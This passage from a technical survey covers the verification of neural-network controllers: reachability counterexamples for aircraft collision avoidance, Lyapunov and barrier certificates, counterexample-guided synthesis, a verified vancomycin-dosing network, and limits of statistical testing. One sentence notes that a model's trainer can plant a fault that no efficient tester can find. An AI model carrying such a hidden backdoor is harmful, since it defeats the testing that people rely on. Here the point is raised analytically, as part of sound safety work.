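The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states without rounding, and the original networks failed as well. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input to the network.

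Because many failures involved a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again. Random simulation would probably have missed this boundary. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no near-collision occurred with the controlled aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

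The positive proof applies only to the system with rounding, checks the distance only once per second, and depends on the ideal assumptions. The counterexamples apply to the original networks. Designers could partly close this gap by making rounding a permanent part of the controller, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof would then cover the controller they deploy, much as verifying an extracted automaton does when the automaton replaces the network.

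### When the controller has only an estimate of the state

All these results assume that the controller receives the true state. A real controller receives an estimate from sensors, and that estimate may be wrong. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, allow the estimate to differ from the true state by up to a given bound and look for the worst sequence of errors.

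They also work backwards, but compute a function V instead of a set. For each state x and time t, V(x, t) is the system's smallest margin to failure from time t onward in the worst case. At the final time, V is the current margin. At each earlier time, it is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest value of V among the states the system can move to next. States with a positive value are safe until the final time. In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid.

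For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could issue for any estimate within the error bound. The calculation then uses the worst command within those bounds, which makes the result conservative because the network may never issue that command.

One example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues could verify the controller for error bounds wide enough to contain 99.68% of the errors in a test set. With bounds that contain 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but a version with different settings was safe. The guarantee holds only while the errors stay within the bounds, and the errors on roughly one test image in 300 exceeded them.

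The second example is a lunar rover that drives in the dark, where its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second. Turning on the headlights removes the error but uses a lot of energy. For each state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive without headlights, and used these times to decide when to turn the headlights on. They also tested a simplified analysis that simulated 10,000 runs from each state with random errors. It missed many unsafe states, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

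A further comparison measured how quickly NNV's set-based errors accumulate. Both methods received the same network, obstacle and error bounds. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as the other method's after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed the set in a new box at each step. Without these boxes, the ratio after 1 second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the computation became intractable beyond 1 second.

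The grid avoids the wrapping effect, but it only approximates the value function numerically, so a strict proof would also need a bound on that error. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the three variables in the NNV comparison require a million grid points, and the 12 variables of the quadrotor would require 10²⁴.

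## Can safety or stability be proved for all time?

The proof that the cruise controller keeps its distance covers 5 seconds. To cover 10 seconds, a reachability tool would have to work through another 50 decisions, starting from an enclosure that may already contain states the system can't reach. The tool can prove safety for all time this way only if one enclosure falls inside an earlier one.

With a certificate function, a verifier does not have to follow endless runs. It checks one inequality over a region of states, which establishes that no single step from any of those states can make the certificate's value worse. No sequence of steps can then make it worse either.

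### A number that falls at every step

In the one-dimensional system from the previous section, x' = x + u, the command u = −0.5x halves the state at every step. The function V(x) = x² therefore falls to a quarter of its value at each step, unless x is already 0. After t steps, V is 0.25ᵗ times its initial value, so x must approach 0.

V is a Lyapunov function. Li and colleagues give these conditions for a closed loop that moves from x to g(x) in one step and should settle at x*:

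V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ > 0.

In the example, κ is 0.75. In continuous time, the last condition instead limits the rate of change of V: ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x), where f(x) is the state's velocity and ∇V is the gradient of V.

Suppose a trained network approximates −0.5x, and its output may be off by up to 0.1. Then |x'| is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| > 0.2. From x = 0.1, an error of 0.1 moves the state to 0.15, and V rises. The inequality proves only that every run approaches the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and that a run starting inside this interval stays there. No better result is possible from this error bound, because a network that is always off by +0.1 could hold the state at 0.2 forever.

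Li and colleagues have a general version for bounded disturbances, which allows V to rise by up to ν because of the disturbance:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν.

The state then never leaves the set where V ≤ ρ, provided that ρ is at least ν/κ and the set lies within the region checked. In the example, (0.5x + e)² is at most 0.5x² + 2e² for any error e. With κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.02, ν/κ is 0.04, which is the value of V at |x| = 0.2.

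Most controllers work only from part of the state space, so the proof must also show that runs stay where the condition holds. Even if V falls throughout a box, a run can leave the box, so Li and colleagues certify only the part of it where V < ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier checks that either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required factor and the next state is still in the box. A run that starts in the certified part is therefore still there after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. All such runs converge to the target, so the certified part lies within the region of attraction.

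In continuous time, the verifier must also check that the motion points inwards wherever the certified set touches the edge of the box. The check usually leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, since it is hard to design a smooth neural V that meets the conditions exactly there. The proof then shows that every run enters this neighbourhood in finite time and stays in it.

### Safety, convergence and noise

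Other certificates follow the same pattern. The table gives their conditions for a system that moves in steps:

| Certificate | What the verifier checks at every state in the region | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function V | V is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) | Runs that stay in the region converge to the target |
| Barrier function h | h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, with 0 < α ≤ 1 | A run that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 |
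| Contraction metric M | One step multiplies the distance between nearby states by at most ρ < 1 | Runs converge to each other |
| Supermartingale V | V ≥ 0, and the expected value of V(x') is at most V(x) | V ever reaches λ with probability at most V(x₀)/λ |

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, h may fall no faster than α·h, so it may fall quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all on the boundary. This condition proves safety but not progress toward the target. If u is always 0 in the example, x never moves, so it stays within any safe interval it starts in but gets no closer to the target. Stability does not imply safety either, because a stable system can move far from the target before it returns. A Lyapunov function V proves both stability and safety if the set where V < ρ contains no unsafe states.

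A related certificate, the control barrier function, requires only that each state have some permitted command that satisfies the inequality. It therefore shows that a safe command exists, but not that the network will output one.

Contraction metrics are useful for a drone that has to follow a changing path instead of settling at one point. The matrix M(x) defines distances near x by giving a small displacement δ the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. With ordinary distance and u = −0.5x, two states that are 0.4 apart are 0.2 apart after one step. For a network that approximates this controller, the verifier has to bound how quickly the output error changes with x. A bound of 0.1 on the error itself is not enough, because errors of opposite sign could push two neighbouring states apart. If the error's slope never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, each step multiplies distances by at most 0.6.

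Supermartingales deal with random behaviour. Suppose a faulty actuator reverses the command −0.5x with probability 0.1, so that the state grows by half instead of halving. A run that starts at 0.1 goes past 1 after six reversals in a row, so no proof can rule this out. However, the expected value of x² after one step is

0.9 · 0.25x² + 0.1 · 2.25x² = 0.45x²,

which makes x² a supermartingale. Its initial value is 0.01, so by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability of ever reaching |x| = 1 is at most 1%. A better certificate gives a better bound. The function |x|⁵ also falls on average, to 0.79 of its value, and reduces the bound to 1 in 100,000. If the noise has a fixed size instead of shrinking with the state, x² rises on average near 0, and the bound it gives grows with the number of steps.

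### Finding a certificate with counterexamples

The conditions are a way to check a certificate, but someone has to find one first. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train the certificate together with the controller:

1. A learner proposes a controller u and a certificate V. V is a network with smooth tanh units, because the condition involves its gradient.
2. A solver called dReal searches the region for a state in which V is not positive or does not fall.
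3. If dReal returns such a state, the learner adds it to the training data and continues training. If there is none, the loop ends.

This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). The learner minimises the average violation over sampled states,

average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)²,

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Only dReal covers the states between the samples. When dReal reports that no violation exists, that is correct. A violation that it does report may be a near miss, but this does no harm because the learner only uses it as another training point.

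Chang and colleagues start training from LQR, the standard linear controller for small deviations, because training rarely finds a good controller from random parameters. They note that the controller is almost always linear in practice, so the neural part of these early results is mainly the certificate.

| System | State variables | Checked up to this distance from the target | Radius left out around the target | Learning time | Solver time |
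|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | – | 0.1 | 1,455 | 51 |

The times are probably in seconds. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For the last two systems, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those results are not strictly proved. They also left out states around the target, which they call physically insignificant, though 0.2 radians is a tilt of 11 degrees for the pendulum.

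*Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) criticises this gap, but during training it looks for violations only on a dense grid, which leaves out the states between grid points. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural controllers and also covered drones in two and three dimensions. Its pendulum certificate applies to a network that approximates the pendulum's equations. The certified region is small, and simulated runs with the original equations converged even from outside it. For the pendulum and path tracking, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) reports regions several times larger than earlier methods did.

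### Why the loop may never end

Both L* and CEGIS have a learner that proposes and a teacher that corrects. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) treats them as two cases of one framework, which differ in the queries the learner can make and in how many answers are acceptable. L* has to find one particular language, while a CEGIS learner looking for a certificate can stop at any valid one. If x² is valid, so are 2x², x⁴ and |x|.

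Each counterexample is less informative here than in L*, although having many acceptable answers should make the search easier. In L*, a counterexample leads to a new state, and the target has only m states, so the loop must end. A state that violates a Lyapunov condition does not show whether V or u is wrong, and correcting either may cause a violation elsewhere. Because the states and the network's parameters are real numbers, no count like m limits the number of rounds.

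The loop can fail to end even when the learner has only one number to find. Suppose V falls only where |x| < 1, and the learner is looking for a radius r such that V falls wherever |x| < r. It proposes r = 2, and the verifier returns the violating state 1.5. The learner reduces r to 1.5, which excludes that state, and the verifier returns 1.25. If this continues, r approaches 1 but is always too large, although every proposal is consistent with all the counterexamples so far. A learner that reduces r by a further 10% each time succeeds with its fourth proposal, 0.93. This is one reason to train with a safety margin.

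Jha and Seshia study whether better counterexamples help a learner eventually settle on a correct program, where the programs decide membership in a language. A learner with unlimited memory can learn no more by always receiving the smallest counterexample than by receiving arbitrary ones. It can learn strictly less if every counterexample must be smaller than some correct example it has already seen. Engineers impose a similar limit when they simulate a system only for as long as its longest known correct run, which hides any error that takes longer to appear.

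With limited memory, a learner can again learn the same classes from arbitrary counterexamples as from the smallest ones. With size-limited counterexamples, it can now learn some classes that it can't learn from the other two kinds, but it fails on others. A possible explanation is that the size limit gives the learner some information about earlier examples it has had to forget.

These theorems are about whether a learner ever succeeds, not how long it takes. The choice of counterexample can greatly affect speed, as it does for finite automata when the learner has only equivalence queries. CEGIS is also certain to end if there are finitely many candidates and every answer provides new information. Networks with 32-bit parameters satisfy the first condition, but there are far too many of them for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

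### Training against the verifier's bounds

Li and colleagues say that CEGIS usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that the finished networks may be hard to verify even if they are correct. Certified training addresses the second problem by including the verifier's bound in the training objective. The learner divides the region into boxes and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the certificate condition in each. The loss measures how far these bounds fall below zero, and gradient descent adjusts the networks to raise them. If a box still fails, the learner splits it.

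Certified training uses bounds that each cover a whole box of states, whereas a counterexample in counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) corrects the networks at only one state. Li and colleagues report that, on a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, networks from certified training were five times faster to verify than those from CEGIS.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) apply this approach to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They train one network as the controller and another as the contraction metric, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region allows positions within 10 of the origin and velocities within 5 in each direction, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. Training took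 644 seconds on a desktop computer and ended with a proof of contraction for the whole region.

Much of this efficiency comes from the way they write the condition. With a single state variable, it requires the following expression never to be positive:

Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ².

Here Θ² is the metric, Θ̇ is the rate of change of Θ, J is the slope of the closed loop's motion and c is the required rate of contraction. The expression can be factored as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)). For Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1 and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the original form and −5 to 0 for the factored form. Only the factored form proves the condition, because Θ appears fewer times in it.

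With ten variables, the expression is a 10 × 10 matrix, and bound propagation gives a range for each entry. Checking every combination of lowest and highest values would involve 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but Jiří Rohn's 1994 theorem reduces this to 1,024. The learner also starts with 1% of the region and enlarges it whenever the loss reaches zero. Shen and Chou similarly train for finite-time reachability by gradually increasing the time horizon and the size of the disturbances.

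The certificate guarantees less for all time than the size of the region suggests, because it applies only while runs stay in the region. Some simulated runs left the region and later returned. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a condition that prevents runs from leaving. If a ball of radius R around every point of the planned path fits inside the region, runs that start within R/√50 of the path converge to the path. But roll and pitch are limited to 0.39 radians, so even for level flight through the middle of the region, the condition covers only starts within about 0.056 of the path, measured across all ten variables together. The condition is conservative, and the true safe distance may be larger.

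### A drug controller with no time limit

If the plant is simple enough, a person can build a certificate without training a network for it. They work out by hand what the controller must satisfy, use a verifier to check that the controller network satisfies it, and prove the rest in a proof assistant. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. The property to prove is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the controller gives.

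The network receives the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and proposes a dose every 12 hours. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Sirman and colleagues trained it on data from 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a set of rules.

In their model, a dose D adds the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V_d(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

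Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and V_d is the volume over which the drug spreads. The concentration from each dose peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses.

The property required of the network is that each dose fits into the room that is left:

current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ C_safe.

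For example, if the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. For a given patient, the peak is a fixed number times the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output. Marabou, the network verifier, can't handle the exponentials in the drug model, but it can check this linear condition. It proved the property for every concentration from 0 to the limit and all permitted values of the other four inputs.

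A proof by induction in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) extends the result from one dose to any number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due. The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so all earlier doses have already peaked and their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds no more than its peak, and Marabou has shown that this fits under the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The state can't drift out of bounds as it might in a long reachability computation, because each step of the induction starts from the same assumption.

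Sirman and colleagues connect the two proofs by writing the property once in a specification language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. The exponentials in the peak are generally irrational, so Marabou uses fractions slightly above and below them, and the Rocq proof must show that these fractions are valid bounds. The Rocq theorem holds for any patient constants that meet its assumptions, but Marabou needs specific numbers, so each new set of constants requires another check of the network.

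Marabou can't handle the strict inequalities that arise when it searches for a violation of a "less than or equal" condition, so Sirman and colleagues prove slightly stronger properties. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must output a dose smaller than a tiny amount ε, which they count as no dose. A deployed system would also have to round such doses down to zero.

The theorem's total includes only the doses the controller has given. Suppose a patient arrives with the drug already in their blood, and at the second dose 4 units of it remain along with 3 from the first dose. The theorem assumes that the network receives a concentration of 3, so with a limit of 20 it permits a dose that adds 17, which could bring the true total to 24. Adding the original drug to the model as a decaying term should fix this, because that term also only falls, provided that the network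 receives the true concentration.

Rocq assumes Marabou's result is correct without checking it, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole proof. The drug model is also simplified, because it treats the body as a single compartment and assumes that patients take the drug by mouth, whereas doctors usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. Finally, the proven property concerns only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

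## What does testing by random sampling guarantee about a controller?

Without a proof, an engineer can still test a controller by running it many times from randomly drawn starting states. A long series of successful runs limits how high its failure rate is likely to be. PAC learning tests hypotheses about an unknown target in the same way, but here the controller is already built and only its failure rate is unknown.

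### Runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a run fails when its starting state, and any disturbances along the way, come from a distribution D. If p is at least ε, N independent runs all succeed with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN),

which is no more than δ as long as

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

After ln(1/δ)/ε random runs without a failure, the engineer can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of failure p is below ε. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the test takes about 3,000 runs. For ε = one in a billion, it takes about 3 billion.

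A confidence of 95% means that a controller with a failure probability of ε or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the controller has a 95% chance of being good enough. Whether ε = 0.001 is low enough depends on how often the situation arises. If a million cars each meet a suddenly braking vehicle once a day, a failure probability of 0.001 leads to about a thousand violations a day.

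The bound also requires new runs for each controller. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), which computes statistical bounds for a fixed neural controller, draws its test states independently of both training and model selection. Even with new runs, an engineer who retrains after every failed test gives bad controllers repeated chances to pass. If 20 bad controllers each have a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. Angluin's conversion avoids this by halving δ with each test.

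### What aviation demands

For large aircraft in the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, links the severity of a failure to its allowed average probability per flight hour. The last two columns of this table apply the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

| Severity | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 aircraft flying day and night |
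|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly lower safety margins | About 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major: significantly lower safety margins | About 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Under the FAA's guidance, manufacturers must show compliance through safety analyses, supported by tests where necessary, rather than by flying for 3,400 years. No single failure may cause a catastrophe. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and points to disciplined development processes instead. It also considers a calculated probability generally insufficient on its own.

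In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued against testing for such rates. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to let several separately written programs vote. The calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish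 this at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a vote among separately trained networks.

Ten thousand simulators running a hundred times faster than real time would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would be about the simulated aircraft, and at a failure rate of one in a billion, even a tiny error in the simulator could matter more than the sampling error.

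### Statistical model checking

Several methods use random samples to support more than a simple pass:

| Method | What it samples | What it assumes | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | Whole runs, each a success or a failure | Independent runs from a fixed distribution | With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability lies in a stated interval |
| Scenario optimisation | Constraints, such as one for each starting state | Independent draws and, in the basic version, a convex problem | With confidence 1 − δ, the solution violates a new constraint with probability at most ε |
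| Conformal prediction | A numerical score for each calibration run | The calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable | The next score stays below a threshold with probability at least 1 − α |

Statistical model checking simulates a probabilistic system and estimates how likely it is to satisfy a specification. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as it claims. One sound method, the Okamoto bound, estimates a probability to within ±ε from

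k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence that is 1.8 million, about 600 times as many as the zero-failure test needs, because this bound has to work for any failure rate. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also sound and needs fewer runs.

Researchers have found that many existing tools are unsound, often because they use approximations based on the normal distribution. When no run fails, the textbook formula gives an interval that contains only 0. If the true failure probability is 0.001 and the tester makes 50 runs, this happens in 95% of tests, so an interval that is supposed to be right 90% of the time is wrong 95% of the time. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough can also make a sound method unsound, because the sample size then depends on the results.

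*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds statistical model checking into training. Its method trains a neural controller on a set of starting states and then tests it on new random ones. It adds any starting states that lead to failure to the training set, as in counterexample-guided synthesis, but finds them by random testing instead of with a verifier. Once the controller passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and repeats these steps.

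They used ε = δ = 1%, for which about 460 runs without a failure are enough. One task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the other was to fly a quadrotor with 12 state variables to a given point. They compared their controllers with four that they had trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or by variants of it designed for safety. The table gives the estimated probability of violating a safety limit:

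| Controller | Pole, initial region | Pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with Lyapunov reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety penalties | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

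The zeros partly reflect the design, since the method returns only controllers that have passed this kind of test. The other rows are more informative. All four baselines had converged to similar rewards in training, so their learning curves did not indicate that their failure rates would differ so much.

The enlarged region is 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Each initial region comes from a Lyapunov proof for a linear approximation of the system. If these figures measure volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because its region has 12 axes instead of four.

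### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation finds the best solution that satisfies every sampled constraint. For the cruise controller, the engineer could find the largest margin m such that the car stayed at least m above the safe distance in all N runs. With N = 3,000, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new run has at most a 0.001 probability of falling below this margin. Choosing one number from the data therefore requires no more runs than the zero-failure test for the same guarantee.

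Choosing more numbers does. In a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and the others serve as a test of it. With confidence 1 − δ, a new constraint fails with probability at most ε if

the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i)·εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ is at most δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. For d = 1 this is the zero-failure bound again. For d = 10, with ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, N rises to about 15,700. For a million adjustable numbers it would be about a billion, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem in any case.

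Several methods avoid this problem. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) solves a nonconvex problem and then counts the constraints that determine the solution. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use scenario optimisation to assess a controller's stability rather than to train the controller. Their controllers are neural networks that approximate model predictive control, which chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem over the near future.

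The zero-failure bound also applies if the engineer records only the worst result. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) evaluates a learned controller in 150,000 independent closed-loop runs, with one measure for constraint violations and another for stability. If the worst value of a measure is acceptable, the probability of an unacceptable value is at most about 1 in 50,000, with 95% confidence.

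Sampling is riskier for the certificate functions of the previous section. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and a certificate, then adjusts some of the certificate's parameters by solving a linear program over sampled states. The certificate's bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely holds only if its conditions hold at every state, but they may still fail on a small set of states. Even a small set can matter, because a closed loop doesn't visit regions of the state space in proportion to their volume. In the system x' = 0.5x, the interval from −0.001 to 0.001 makes up only 0.1% of the range from −1 to 1, but every run is inside it after ten steps. A certificate that fails throughout that interval and nowhere else passes at about 99.9% of sampled states, but every run reaches a state where it fails.

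### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next run. Suppose an engineer has a formula that predicts the gap between the two cars, and records for each of 99 runs how far the real gap fell below the prediction. If the 95th smallest of these scores is 2 metres, then with probability at least 95%, the real gap in the next run will be no more than 2 metres below the prediction.

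The proof assumes only that the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95% (ties can only raise this probability). The engineer doesn't have to know the distribution or trust the formula, and a bad formula only makes the threshold larger.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check whether a neural controller's runs, with random starting states and disturbances, reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put bands around the trajectories of a system under neural control.

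The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low, and the engineer cannot tell this from the data. Because the guarantee is only an average, conformal prediction seems to need fewer runs. The chance that 999 runs succeed and the next one fails is at most 1 in 1,000, whereas 95% confidence that the failure rate itself is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs.

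### Searching for failures

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on easy cases. Falsification instead treats the search for a failure as an optimisation problem. It usually starts from a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how numerical signals may behave over time, and gives each run a robustness score. For "always keep the safe distance", the score is the smallest margin above that distance during the run, and a negative score means the run broke the rule. A run that scores 3 comes closer to breaking the rule than one that scores 12, so the search tries more starting conditions like those of the first run.

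Other methods choose the next run differently. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a decision tree as a fast substitute for the system to guide the search. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. Its reward favours likely disturbances, so that the search finds plausible failures.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines falsification with reachability analysis. The controllers it tests are short handwritten programs, not neural networks. The car engine controller has four branches, so ten decisions can produce more than a million sequences of branches. RampoNN calculates the range of commands each branch can produce and passes sets of states through a neural model of the plant. If the lowest possible robustness score for a group of sequences is positive, it discards the group and uses falsification to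 search only the rest.

This made finding violations up to 98.27% faster. For the engine with ten decisions, only RampoNN found violations that depended on long sequences of branches, while ordinary falsification reached the three-hour limit. These results depended on a special kind of network that allows tighter bounds. For the largest engine model of this kind, the bounds enclosed about 20 times the volume that random samples covered, compared with about 19,000 times for a ReLU network with the same layers.

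Tsujio and colleagues also used the tool to repair a controller. The tool found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. They added a branch for high speeds, and in about a minute the tool found a new violation in the switch to that branch. It found none in the third version after 17 minutes. The discarded groups are safe if the plant model's stated error bound is correct, but the search may have missed a violation in the remaining groups.

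A guided search that finds no violations doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't draw its runs from the distribution D. An engineer who wants both a guided search and a failure rate has to run a separate random test after the search. Guidance doesn't always help, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues found violations in more networks with random words than with their guided method.

### The distribution and the simulator

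All the statistical guarantees in this section depend on the distribution from which the runs are drawn. Bak and Tran's backward search found a near-collision at a speed for which 150 million simulated encounters had shown none. By the zero-failure bound, near-collisions at such speeds make up less than 1 in 50 million encounters drawn from the simulated distribution. The two results are consistent, but the bound offers little assurance if another pilot or an attacker can deliberately bring about the rare encounter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can also plant a fault that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

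Some methods allow for a change of distribution. *When Environments Shift* (2026) plans with prediction regions meant to remain valid in an environment other than the sampled one. It guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ if the regions are valid and the planner can find a solution at every step. The engineer therefore still needs some knowledge of how the new environment differs from the sampled one.

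Errors in the simulator are harder to notice, because they affect all the runs in the same way and more runs don't reduce them. Curcio and colleagues took controllers from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical test for the smaller region, and tested them in a more realistic simulator. Neither of the two quadrotor controllers completed a course of several waypoints, and one crashed. The new simulator's physics may have been responsible, or the course may have led to states that were rare in the original test. The final controllers completed the course and also flew a real quadrotor in the wind of a powerful fan. Both results are good evidence for the controllers, but the statistical guarantee didn't cover the real flight, because the fan wasn't among the sampled disturbances.

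Measurements from the real system can be used to quantify the simulator's error. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between a learned model and the true system over a fixed period, then designs controllers with enough margin to tolerate it. The bound applies to states like those measured, so it may not hold if a new controller takes the system to different states.

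### Sampling against proof

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic and by whether they cover one step or many. Formal methods are hard to extend from one step to many because the enclosures grow. A random test covers many steps simply by letting each run continue.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. Three thousand 5-second runs of the quadrotor from the closed-loop competition would take about four hours of simulated time, even with a network a thousand times larger. The proofs that two tools found in that competition apply only to a small network, but they cover every permitted starting state, including those too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

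Sampling is therefore the practical choice for large systems when a failure rate of perhaps 1 in 100,000 is acceptable and the engineer can draw realistic runs. For much lower rates, or if an opponent can choose the conditions, only a proof is likely to be convincing, and a proof requires a model small enough to analyse. The two methods can also be combined. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* proves, for its nominal model, that the system obeys its constraints and converges whatever the neural network proposes. It uses random runs only to estimate how often the system follows the network's proposals and how much performance it loses.

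## What does a correct proof leave open, and how is the gap covered?

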